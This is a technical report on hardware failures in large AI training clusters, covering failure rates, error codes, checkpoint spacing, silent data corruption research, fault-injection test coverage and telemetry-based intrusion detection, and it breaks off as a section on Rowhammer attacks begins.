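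The next step is diagnosis, or finding the machine at fault. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta tool that collects traces from the communication software every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which accelerator is waiting for which. When a job hangs, the tool follows the chain of waiting to the accelerator that never joined the exchange. When a job slows down, the likely cause is the accelerator that spends the least time in exchanges, because it arrives last, when the others are already waiting. In about 1,500 hangs that Meta deliberately caused, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Wang cites production studies in which engineers searching by hand needed over 30 minutes on average, and sometimes days.

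Once the operator knows which node is faulty, the scheduler stops giving it work, a spare takes its place, and the job reloads its last checkpoint. The faulty node goes for repair and should pass a test before it returns to service.

Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) gives figures for automating this whole chain on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. The average time to detect a problem with a node fell from 26.8 hours in March 2025 to 0.6 hours by August. The average time to restart an interrupted job fell from 2.5 hours in March, when operators did everything by hand, to under 10 minutes in July. There was no comparison cluster, and the hardware and its software were maturing over the same months, so automation may not account for all of the improvement. But more reliable chips would mainly make failures rarer, and wouldn't do much to explain why the remaining ones were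 detected so much sooner.

### Reading the error codes

Different XID codes call for different actions. These are the ones Lablup saw on its cluster:

| XID code | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A program tried to use an invalid memory address | Restart the job |
| 43 | The accelerator stopped processing | Restart the job |
| 94 | A memory error that the chip managed to contain | Restart the job |
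| 119 | The chip's internal control processor did not answer in time | Reset the accelerator |
| 145, 149 | A fault on the link between accelerators | Reset the accelerator |
| 79 | The accelerator has "fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer reach it | Reboot the node |

For the first three, Lablup's software retries the job and leaves the node in service. For the others, it isolates the node and moves the job to a spare. If the fault is in the customer's program, swapping the node uses up a spare and the fault recurs on the new node. If the accelerator has dropped off the bus, restarting the job on the same node will fail again.

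A single error code is often not enough to diagnose a fault. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* tells operators to keep the whole message and the surrounding log entries, then apply the first rule that fits from a list ordered by priority. A rule may require several codes to appear together or another code to be absent. The operator should look up the code by itself only if no rule fits. The guidance is for tenants, who can restart their own programs but may need the cloud company for any work on the physical machine.

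*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of a misleading error code in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A customer's job failed with XID 119, and processor use and network traffic dropped at the same time. Rebooting cleared the error, but it came back when training resumed. The accelerator was healthy and didn't need the reset that the table above lists for this code. The driver version in the customer's software package didn't match the one on the virtual machine.

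That case was one of about 1,300 incidents on Azure's AI clusters between April 2023 and March 2024. Accelerator problems made up 52.5% of them, and the same faults kept coming back, whereas a software bug tends to stop once someone patches it. The median incident took 52.5 hours to mitigate, and the mean was 83 hours. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the fact that the customer can't see the hardware and the cloud company can't see the customer's settings. Customers also describe the same fault in different ways. Samples of ten reports with one underlying cause typically contained five to eight distinct descriptions.

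Those 52.5 hours are the time a support case took to resolve, while the ten minutes on Microsoft's other cluster are the time a job was stopped. The two figures aren't comparable, because a job can be running on different nodes while the case stays open.

### How often large clusters fail

The most widely used failure rate comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. On up to 16,384 accelerators, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts this to a rate per accelerator:

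16,384 accelerators × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 50,000 accelerator-hours per failure

An accelerator running alone at this rate would fail about once in six years. Dividing by the number of accelerators gives a failure about every three hours on Meta's cluster, every half hour on 100,000 accelerators and every three minutes on a million. (The rate counts every interruption, including those due to software or the network, so it describes a whole cluster and not the chips alone.)

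Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators. With eight accelerators per server, the Llama 3 rate was 3.8 in the same unit, so the rate fell by about 40%. Meta had fixed particular failure modes and become quicker to isolate malfunctioning chips.

At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would be interrupted every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues report an interruption every 18 minutes at that size, nearly three times as often as simple proportion would predict. One possible reason is that a job of that size spans several buildings, which adds network equipment that can fail. Another is that its machines may have been newer and still had early defects. An estimate scaled up from a smaller cluster's rate is therefore probably too optimistic.

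Putting the published records into one unit shows how widely they vary:

| Record | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 50,000 |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 83,000 |
| Meta, figure for its largest jobs | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Lablup, training runs | 480 | 27,000 |
| Microsoft Research, first months of a new accelerator | Over 1,600 | 7,000 |

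The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Lablup's includes every training run that ended abnormally and Microsoft's includes disruptions anywhere on the cluster. Still, the sevenfold gap between Llama 3 and the new accelerators is probably too big to be explained by differences in counting. Microsoft also found that many faults on the new chips had no defined error code.

The causes of failure also change, so detection rules that worked on the last cluster need revising for the next one. On Meta's later job, faulty computing circuits dropped from first place to fourth, with 7.4% of interruptions, and accelerator memory became the leading cause at 22.9%. Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections, which had caused very few interruptions before, caused 18.0%, partly because of a firmware bug that left storage drives unable to accept new data. Silent data corruption caused some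 of the remaining interruptions. On Lablup's cluster, links between accelerators were the most common identified cause, with 5 of 17 failures.

### How often to save, and what a restart costs

The failure rate also goes into the Young/Daly rule for spacing checkpoints, which Epoch AI derives by adding up two losses. If a save takes time *S* and the job saves once every *T*, saving uses up a fraction *S*/*T* of the time. If failures come once every *M* on average, each one destroys about half an interval of work, a fraction *T*/(2*M*). Saving more often raises the first loss and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

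−*S*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, which gives *T* = √(2*SM*)

At that interval the two losses are equal.

During most of the training on Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and a run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. The interval between saves that would lose the least time was therefore √(2 × 18 × 202,320) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. The developers saved every 133.5 minutes, and lost 0.2% of their time to saving and 2.0% to repeated work. At 45 minutes they would have lost about 0.7% to each, or 1.3% altogether. Over the 1,294 hours of training in the record, the difference is roughly 11 hours on the whole cluster. Lablup could only estimate the 18 seconds, from readings taken every 30 seconds, but the best interval grows only with the square root of the save time. If a save took twice as long, the best interval would be 64 minutes.

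The formula leaves out restart time, which doesn't depend on how often the job saves. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. On very large clusters, restarts can become the main source of lost time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on nearly 100,000 accelerators took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

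Meta's experience with restarts complicates Epoch AI's conclusion that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. Epoch's formula for lost time counts saving and repeated work but not restarts. With Meta's 2.5-second saves, the formula gives a breaking point of around 70 million accelerators, yet restarts caused Meta serious trouble at 100,000. The conclusion may still hold, because there are ways around the problem. Meta raised useful time from 44% to 80% by letting the healthy copies of the model continue while one recovers. This required a new way of training, and faster saving would not have been enough.

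Lablup's software could retry a failed job automatically after a 10-minute delay, without waiting for a person to restart it. Over 73 days it produced 12 chains of automatic retries, and 4 of them (33.3%) resumed training. Of 104 sessions that people started by hand, 13 (12.5%) reached training. Lablup presents this as a success rate 2.7 times higher for automatic retries, but acknowledges that a chain has the advantage of several attempts.

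That advantage is large enough to make the comparison unreliable. The 12 chains contained 73 attempts, about six each. If each manual attempt had an independent 12.5% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 55% of the time (1 − 0.875⁶), whereas only 4 of the 12 chains succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, since whatever stopped the first will often stop the second, and one chain failed 30 times in a row. The sample is also small. A standard 95% confidence interval for 4 successes out of 12 runs from about 10% to 65%, so the chains' true success rate could be lower than the manual one.

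Timing is a better argument for automatic retries. People usually restarted a job faster than the software did, after a median of 2 minutes compared with 11, but they sometimes took more than seven hours, for instance at night. Three of the four successful retry chains needed only one retry. Repeating the same attempt after that was mostly wasteful, and Lablup suggests waiting longer before each retry and using the error code to decide whether to retry at all.

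### Faults that raise no alarm

All of this assumes that the fault produces a signal. Lablup identified 21 failures of individual nodes but located only 10 of them through XID codes. Of the other 11, three were hardware failures without a code, four were nodes that had slowed down, and four had no known cause.

Even where a code appeared, it came after the accelerator had stopped. To find earlier signs, Lablup took the 10 failures with codes and compared each failing node's metrics with those of the other 59 nodes doing the same job. Some metrics diverged sharply, but none stood out across all types of failure. On one node, the number of interrupts (signals from devices to the processor) fell from about 300,000 per half-minute to under 100,000, but only at the moment of failure. When the same node had the same kind of link fault three weeks later, different metrics gave the strongest signal.

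One accelerator never produced an error code, but its memory showed signs of trouble long before the chip failed. It kept replacing worn rows with spare ones, slowly at first and then rapidly, for a total of more than 200 rows, until the server stopped recognising the chip. NVIDIA says operators can ignore correctable errors like these. Lablup thinks a rapid rise in them deserves attention, which seems sensible, though the evidence comes from one chip.

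Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied failures with even less warning at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany. From 69 accelerator incidents, they picked out seven in which accelerators fell off the bus, five of which had complete records. Temperature and power readings generally looked normal, then disappeared because the monitoring software could no longer reach the chip.

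Monitoring can easily mishandle missing data, because a missing reading crosses no threshold and analysts often fill gaps with estimates before they look for anomalies. GWDG's nodes run a health check every 30 minutes that should detect a missing accelerator, but in June 2025 the check detected one many hours after its data had disappeared. (Lockwood, in *revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, quotes Meta's description of more frequent checks, run every five minutes.) The remedy is to raise an alarm whenever data disappears.

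Bidollahkhani and colleagues also tried adding signs of trouble in the monitoring system, such as slow or incomplete readings, to the usual temperature data. Each method could raise alarms in only 1% of the time windows. The best method's average warning time rose from 20 minutes to 70, but the median was just 15 minutes. These warnings were also for periods of unusual temperature drift, used as a stand-in for failures, so they don't show that anyone can predict when an accelerator will fall off the bus.

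In a fail-slow fault, a component keeps working, but too slowly. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes several from Amazon's training clusters. When an accelerator's network adapter fails, the communication software can send its traffic through a neighbour's adapter. The job continues and no hardware alarm goes off, but in one case each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Over a run as long as Llama 3's, that would waste almost two days. Heat can also cause fail-slow faults. One accelerator that warmed from 50°C to 77°C cut its clock speed from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz to prevent damage.

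Nodes that work but run slowly pass the standard health checks, which mostly test whether the hardware works, not how fast it runs under a long, realistic load. To catch them, Amazon tracked the time per training step, along with temperature, power and network errors, and put nodes through a realistic test before they joined a job. The variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%.

Slowdowns are common and last long enough to matter. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, reports that those caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that hardware faults can last much longer. But faulty hardware isn't always the cause. Lablup cites a study in which slow workers affected 42.5% of training jobs and wasted 10.4% of accelerator time, mainly because the software had divided the work unevenly or paused to free memory, which replacing nodes would not fix.

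Lablup's operators had no measurements of individual training steps, so they noticed slow nodes only by comparing whole sessions. They then kept suspect nodes out of the large job by giving them small tasks of their own. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for over half of all exclusions. That share partly reflects the operators' practice of leaving out a suspect node for session after session, so it may overstate how much of the trouble those three nodes caused. Excluding suspect nodes often used up the cluster's three spares.

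### Why false alarms matter so much

With so few spares, an operator can't pull out a node at every odd reading. Failures are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Lablup's 504 accelerators ran for 55 days, or 27,720 accelerator-days, and had 10 failures that XID codes identified. A detector that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged just 1% of the healthy accelerator-days would produce about 277 false alarms, or about five a day. Only 9 of its 286 alarms, or 3%, would be real. To get down to one false alarm for each real one, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03% of healthy accelerator-days.

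Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, tackled this problem with data from a ByteDance cluster. Their system, Falcon, compares each accelerator with others in the same server that are running the same task, so that a general rise in workload doesn't look like a fault. It raises an alarm only if several recent readings look risky, and then stays quiet for a while so as not to repeat itself. It also uses a separate model for each type of fault. They tested it on later data than it had learned from, and counted a warning as correct if the fault followed within 48 hours:

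| Fault | Share of warnings that were correct | Share of faults caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 63% | 80% | 23 hours |
| Failure to replace worn memory rows | 61% | 42% | 22 hours |
| Too many uncorrectable memory errors | 67% | 33% | 17 hours |
| Unexplained power error | 22% | 70% | 36 hours |

A day's notice is enough to move a job in an orderly way. But for every type of fault except overheating, either the system missed most of the faults or most of its warnings were wrong. A competing method caught every case of uncorrectable memory errors but also raised 121 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of its warnings were correct.

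The shares of correct warnings also depend on how many healthy cases the test included, so they may not hold for a whole cluster. Results from deployment are a better guide. ByteDance deployed the system for the memory-row fault and tuned it to avoid false alarms, because each alarm meant moving work and inspecting a machine. 80% of its alerts in service proved correct within two days. Such tuning normally makes a system miss more faults. That can be reasonable for a training cluster, because a missed fault means restarting from the last checkpoint, which the operator has to be ready for anyway.

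Missing an intruder can do far more harm than a restart, so a security team has reason to tolerate more false alarms than a hardware team would.

### Using telemetry to look for intruders

Some of operators' maintenance data can also help with security. An accelerator that draws full power when the scheduler has given it no work may be running an unauthorized job, such as cryptocurrency mining. Operators can also use telemetry to tell roughly what kind of work an accelerator is doing.

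In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 accelerator. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the accelerator ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software used the pattern of the current to distinguish between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training is identifiable mainly by a brief dip in power when each step updates the weights.

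They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. For each disguise, the software learned from examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An extra rule that checked for the dip raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training considerably. These are impressive results for one accelerator repeating one task in a loop. A working node has eight accelerators and a changing mix of jobs, and false alarms become a problem again. A day contains 17,280 five-second samples, so an error rate of 3% means about 500 mistakes per accelerator per day. Combining many samples would help, unless the software misclassifies the same workload every time.

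Gargiulo and Kulp's work is meant for governments or inspectors who want to check whether a company is secretly training a model, so they used their own sensor. The accelerator also reports its power draw, and a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari reliably identified training from such readings when the operator had nothing to hide. But these readings pass through software on the server, and whoever controls the server can falsify them or replay old ones.

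In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress an accelerator's counters. An intruder with full control of a node can do the same. They add that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log of its own activity. They propose sending the accelerator small computing tasks and timing its answers, which should arrive late if it is secretly busy with something else. The tasks use power and interfere with real work, and the researchers describe the results as indications rather than proof.

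Accurate readings can also miss an intruder. Someone who trains a model on a stolen account produces the same heat, power and error counts as the account's owner. Someone who copies a checkpoint from storage may not touch an accelerator at all. To catch them, an operator has to compare the machines' activity with what it has authorised, using records of logins, scheduled jobs and access to storage. It should keep those records where an intruder on the node can't rewrite them.

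## What deliberate fault injection shows about recovery

Fault injection can reveal monitoring failures that don't appear in operating records. If engineers cause a fault and no alarm follows, they know that the monitoring missed it. They can also follow the recovery until the job restarts.

Chaos engineering is fault injection on systems that are doing real work. On a training cluster, a test might go like this:

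1. The engineers write down the response they expect. For example, if a node loses its network card, a spare should replace the node and the job should resume within 15 minutes.
2. They limit the possible damage by choosing a small job, saving a checkpoint first and agreeing when to call off the test.
3. They disable one network card.
4. They compare what happens with what they wrote down.
5. They repair whatever went wrong and run the test again.

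The written expectation matters because, without a stated recovery time, a job that resumes after two hours can pass for a success. The limits matter more in AI training than in most computing because switching off one node can stop a whole training job, whereas a company can switch off one in a thousand of its web servers without users noticing. Operators therefore have good reason to do much of this testing before a cluster enters service, or away from the main job.

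### Simulators, software and physical machines

What a test can prove depends on where the engineers put the fault:

- In a simulator, a program imitates the circuits of a chip and the engineers break one of them. This shows how a defect turns into a wrong number, but it is far too slow for training a model.
- In software, the engineers change values while a real program runs on healthy hardware. This is fast enough for complete training runs and shows what a given error does to a model. It can't show that faulty chips really produce that error.
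- On physical machines, the engineers disconnect a cable or change a setting in a controller. Only these tests can show that the actual alarms, repair software and staff respond correctly. They are slow and can damage equipment, so operators run few of them.

### Test plans that miss most of the paths

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the test plans for three generations of AI servers at an unnamed hyperscale operator (one of the largest data centre companies). Three of the four authors work at Meta and the fourth is at Binghamton University. The paper divides the recovery system into four layers. Hardware, such as accelerators and power supplies, produces signs of a fault. Firmware, including the BMC's, measures and reports them. Management software collects the reports and diagnoses the fault.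 Orchestration software then takes the node out of service, arranges the repair and returns the node to work.

To find out how much of this a test plan reaches, they draw a graph. Each point is a subsystem, and an edge runs from one subsystem to another if a fault can spread that way. A test exercises an edge if it causes a fault at or before the start of the edge and the effect reaches the end. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

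coverage = edges exercised ÷ all edges

A small invented cluster shows why this differs from counting tests. It has eight edges and a plan of 100 tests. Each test causes a different accelerator error and confirms that the health checker, part of the management software, detects it.

| Edge | 100 accelerator tests | One pump test |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump → accelerator | No | Yes |
| Power supply → accelerator | No | No |
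| Accelerator → health checker | Yes | No |
| Accelerator → BMC | No | Yes |
| BMC → health checker | No | Yes |
| Health checker → repair software | No | Yes |
| Repair software → accelerator | No | Yes |
| Repair software → BMC | No | No |

All 100 tests pass, but they cover only one edge in eight, or 12.5%. The engineers then slow down a cooling pump. An accelerator overheats, the BMC reports the temperature, the health checker attributes the fault to the accelerator, and the repair software resets it. The accelerator goes back into service and overheats again because nobody has fixed the pump. Each component works as designed, so no test of a single component would have found the problem. This test covers five new edges and raises coverage to 75%.

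The operator's real plans for validating new hardware closely resemble the 100 accelerator tests. On the oldest platform, Alpha, 233 tests exercised 7 of 34 edges (20.6%). On its successor, Beta, 459 tests exercised 7 of 29 (24.1%), and on the newest, Gamma, 384 tests exercised 5 of 20 (25.0%). Beta's plan had almost twice as many tests as Alpha's but exercised the same number of edges. None of the three plans tested the behaviour of firmware, orchestration software or cross-layer faults. Adding a single cross-layer test to Alpha's plan would have doubled its coverage to 41.2%.

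Faults in service often cross layers. Alpha produced 72,550 repair tickets over four years, and 49% of them involved more than one layer. Tickets confined to one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while those that spanned all four took 36.5 days.

We can't conclude from the large gap in resolution time that better testing would have closed it. Only 528 tickets, or 0.7%, spanned all four layers, and faults that complex would probably take longer to repair however the system was tested. The edges are also less certain than the percentages suggest, because Kulkarni and colleagues drew one wherever two subsystems appeared together in at least 50 tickets, which can happen when two parts fail independently. At least one of the counts can't be right as described, since it puts two subsystems together in 80,493 tickets, more than the whole collection contains.

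### Choosing the next test

Kulkarni and colleagues propose choosing each test in the light of the ones before it. They combine six classes of fault with every subsystem to get a list of possible tests, and score each one:

score = 0.4 × past frequency + 0.3 × reach + 0.3 × share of its edges not yet tested

Past frequency comes from the repair tickets, and reach is the share of all subsystems that the fault could eventually affect. The engineers run the test with the highest score, mark the edges it exercised and rescore the remaining tests. If the fault spreads unexpectedly, they add the new edge to the graph and create up to two more tests for it.

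In simulation, this method covered every edge after 10 tests on Alpha, 12 on Beta and 9 on Gamma. Each test takes much more work than a simple health check. Kulkarni and colleagues count a test of all four layers as eight simple ones, and still estimate the effort on Gamma at about 37 units, compared with 384 for the existing plan.

Most of that gain doesn't depend on the scoring. Picking tests from the same list at random typically reached full coverage in 14 tests on Beta and 11 on Gamma, only two more than the adaptive method needed. An operator could therefore get most of the benefit just by writing tests that cross layers.

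Full coverage is also a weaker result than it sounds. On Alpha, the edges came from old tickets, and the simulation counted an edge as exercised if those tickets showed a fault spreading along it, so complete coverage was almost inevitable. The simulation shows that ten well-chosen tests could reach every known path, but nobody ran those tests. Coverage also measures only where the engineers looked, so an operator could reach 100% even if recovery failed every time.

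The physical tests are more informative, although there were only four, all on Gamma:

- The team introduced network errors at a rate too low for the card's firmware to log. The BMC's log stayed empty, but the management software detected the fault from a rising error counter.
- They imitated a fault in a control chip on a server board. This kind of fault makes sensors disappear, and no alarm followed because the health checks covered only sensors that still gave readings. GWDG's missing accelerator data caused similar trouble.
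- They sent a coolant leak signal and an overheating signal at the same time. The software recommended two separate urgent repairs, although one cooling failure could explain both.
- They lowered a temperature threshold in a BMC, which then reported a critical temperature on a machine that was much cooler. The management software accepted the report without checking it against the sensor.

Kulkarni and colleagues count all four as confirmations because the faults travelled along the predicted edges. Three of the four also exposed a flaw in the operator's monitoring or diagnosis that the existing plan of 384 tests would have missed. But none of the four reached the orchestration layer, so they don't show whether the right node would have left service or whether a training job would have resumed.

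A graph made from repair tickets also omits any fault that has never led to a ticket. Kulkarni and colleagues give memory errors that silently corrupt data as an example. Engineers have to study such faults by other means.

### What a faulty chip produces

Silent data corruption is rare on any one accelerator but happens regularly on a large cluster. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites public figures from Meta, which blamed it for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues) reports 18 incidents in 35 million accelerator-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have one about every 19 hours, not counting any that went undetected.

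In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data centre accelerator down to its individual logic gates to see what such errors look like. They fixed one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small programs on the broken design, which took more than three million simulator-hours. Roughly 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 ended in a detected error or a hang.

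The silent cases contained 600 million wrong values. About 51% had turned into zero, 48% were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were NaN or infinity. A check for NaNs, like the one on the Aurora supercomputer, misses about 99% of the wrong values. It will still catch more than 1% of faulty chips, because one defect can corrupt thousands of values and a single NaN is enough to flag the chip.

Fewer than 40% of the errors that flipped bits flipped only one bit, so the many software experiments that inject single flips imitate a minority of real cases. The simulation itself covered only two of the accelerator's many processing blocks, and the small programs it ran were much simpler than training.

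### What corruption does to a model

Tyagi and colleagues tested similar simulated error patterns in real training. They trained small language models, with 124 million or 355 million parameters, from scratch 7,664 times on 16 healthy accelerators, using software to make one of the 16 behave as if it were defective. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the number format, produced a model about as good as one trained without faults. Errors in up to 1% of training steps did not measurably harm the model's predictions, but errors in 5% or more did.

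In some runs with bad outcomes, the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, jumped and then recovered, while in others it kept rising. The most troublesome runs finished without any alarm, either with a loss slightly above normal or with a normal loss but altered weights. Some models with a near-normal loss still scored worse on two language tests, so monitoring the loss alone can miss damage to the model.

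The number format affected how often each outcome occurred. With the 16-bit format FP16, 17% of the smaller model's runs crashed and 11% finished with a changed model. With an 8-bit format, 42% crashed but only 0.5% finished with a changed model. The 8-bit result may be easier to manage, because an operator can restart a crashed run but may never notice that a finished run produced a damaged model.

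In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) of the Technical University of Berlin flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A computer stores these numbers roughly in scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits were the least likely to flip, which may help explain why so many of the runs in *LLM-PRISM* survived.

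The studies reached different conclusions about which part of training is most vulnerable. Each step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes gradients (the direction and size of the change each weight needs). Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass mostly faded, while errors in the backward pass caused the serious damage. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in forward outputs were among the most harmful, while errors in the weight gradients did little because averaging across 16 accelerators diluted them. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that forward-pass errors in the queries and keys, which determine which words the model relates to each other, caused lasting damage even though they barely affected the loss at the time.

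Differences in method could explain much of this. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits on one accelerator, with no averaging, while Xia and colleagues flipped four bits in each of up to 100,000 values. None of these experiments alone is enough for an operator to decide which calculations to leave unprotected.

### Detecting and repairing a bad step

The simplest defence is to skip a training step if its loss is NaN. In the experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, this turned many crashes into brief jumps in the loss, but some FP16 runs still produced badly degraded models.

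Altenbernd and colleagues instead watch how much the weights change. Let *R* be the typical size of the update in whichever part of the model is changing most, and Δ*R* the difference in *R* between one step and the next. Their detector raises an alarm when

Δ*R* > *μ* / (*α*√Δ*G*)

where *μ* is the average value of Δ*R* early in training, Δ*G* is any increase in the overall size of the gradients, and *α* sets the sensitivity. They use *α* = 0.05. If Δ*G* is 1, an alarm requires a change 20 times the usual size. If Δ*G* is 100, twice the usual size is enough. After an alarm, the software computes the step again.

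Injecting a fault about once every 100 steps over 10,000 steps raised the largest model's final loss from 3.26 to 3.34. Recomputing the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The two smaller models recovered equally well, and the fault-free runs had no false alarms.

Whether the detector is worth running depends on how often faults occur. It slowed training by about 1%, and each undetected fault set training back 30 to 40 steps. At roughly one harmful fault every 3,500 steps, the detector saves as much time as it uses. If a step takes ten seconds, that is a fault every ten hours. For a run with one fault a week, the detector would use more time than it saved, although sparing engineers a long search might still justify it.

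Xia and colleagues' system, TrainSDC, combines three protections. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. It checks whether the signal passing through a layer has grown much more on one accelerator than on the others. It also multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass, then divides them by the same factor before updating the weights. The multiplication helps because small numbers have mostly zeros in the important exponent bits, and flipping one to a one makes the number far larger. After scaling, more of those bits are ones, so a flip tends to make the number smaller, which does less harm.

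Tests of TrainSDC used two models of about 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and injected a fault in nearly every training step. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training broke down, while training with TrainSDC ended close to the fault-free result. The protection slowed training by 1.7% on one model and 6.8% on the other. It detected 86% and 78% of the large forward-pass faults, but only 43% and 41% of those that corrupted just ten values. Since the models were still almost unharmed, most of the missed faults were probably harmless.

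The researchers turned off the fault before computing the step again, which gave both repair methods an advantage that a real cluster might not offer. A defective accelerator may corrupt the second attempt too. If it makes the same error every time, comparing two calculations on the same chip won't reveal it. Repeating the work on a different machine is a safer check.

### Whether the results carry over to production

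ByteDance looks for faulty chips by repeating the same work on different machines. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective accelerators from its production clusters and built a diagnosis system called SDCHunter. When training behaves oddly, the system splits the cluster in half and runs both halves on the same data from a saved checkpoint. Healthy halves produce bit-for-bit identical results, so a mismatch points to a suspect group of machines. Training resumes without that group within an hour. Engineers then replay the work layer by layer on suspect and healthy machines until they find the faulty chip, which takes less than another hour, compared with days before.

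This works only if training is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give exactly the same outputs. ByteDance had to make calculations and network messages follow a fixed order throughout its software, which altered the time per step by less than 0.01%.

Zheng and colleagues tried several detection methods on both confirmed defective accelerators and artificial faults, which makes their study the best available check on fault injection itself:

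| Method | Real defective accelerators found | Injected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradients | 25% | 16–17% |
| Checking the training software's internal values against limits | 50% | 33% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |
| Saving and comparing all data | 100% | 100% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, so injection was a fair guide to which would work better, but not to the exact rates. Here it made the methods look worse than they were. SDCHunter's 100% covers only accelerators already confirmed as defective, and the system starts looking only after something visible goes wrong. A chip that had shifted a model's weights for months without visible problems might not be in the sample.

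Ordinary stress tests missed most of the defective accelerators. NVIDIA's diagnostic tools found 30% of them, and a popular stress-testing program found 20%. Some chips failed only with particular calculations and data, and error rates ranged from every replay to one in 100 million. Only a quarter of the defects appeared during testing before deployment, and 40% emerged after about a year in service, so passing an acceptance test is weak evidence that a chip will still work correctly a year later.

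The real defects also differed from those in the Berlin experiments, where Altenbernd and colleagues injected every fault into 16-bit matrix multiplications. At ByteDance, the error first appeared in matrix multiplication in only 17% of cases. Zheng and colleagues examined four of those accelerators more closely, and all four did 16-bit multiplications correctly but failed in other number formats. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty nodes that a cloud company had removed from production. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the attempts in that study to catch errors by checking matrix multiplications mostly failed, probably because the faults were elsewhere on the chip. A detector that monitors weight updates could still catch such errors, but the Berlin results don't show how often.

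These results also may not hold at larger scale, because none of the three training experiments used more than 16 accelerators or a model larger than 1.3 billion parameters. With thousands of accelerators, averaging might dilute one chip's errors further, or a single very large value might corrupt the shared result for all of them. SDCHunter provides better evidence about scale, reporting tests on models of 50 billion and 150 billion parameters, with up to 512 accelerators, as well as 40 defective accelerators identified in production.

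The production evidence for continuous detection comes from Lei and colleagues, whose system, AEGIS, uses a lightweight check to look for signs of corruption and a more thorough one to confirm it. Over those 35 million accelerator-hours, AEGIS traced the 18 incidents to 13 faulty accelerators and slowed training by 0.86%. That slowdown is low enough to make constant checking practical on a large cluster, but the share of corruption AEGIS caught is unknown.

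## What laboratory attacks reveal about accelerators and their controllers

A defective chip corrupts whatever data passes through it, but an attacker can cause similar errors on purpose and target the data that prevents one program from accessing another's memory. Security researchers try such attacks on machines they own or rent, and usually warn the manufacturer before they publish.

Laboratory attacks show that a protection can fail under the conditions tested, but not how often it fails on real clusters. All the attacks on accelerators described here assume that the attacker can already run a program on the card. Any paying customer can do that on a neocloud's shared machines, but on a company's private training cluster the attacker would have to be a dishonest employee or someone who has already broken in.

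### How Rowhammer works

Memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory in these experiments refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. Opening, or activating, a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows next to it. A program that opens the same rows thousands of times between refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit flips, even if the program has no permission to use that cell. This effect is called Rowhammer. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues reported that the first flip typically took about 11,000 activations on the cards they tested.

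An accelerator card and the server it sits in, called the host, can have several protections:

- The memory chips look for heavily used rows and give their neighbours an extra refresh. All five attacks below evaded this defence.
- On the cards in these studies, error-correcting code (ECC) can correct one wrong bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two. It takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow work by up to 10%, so it is often off by default.
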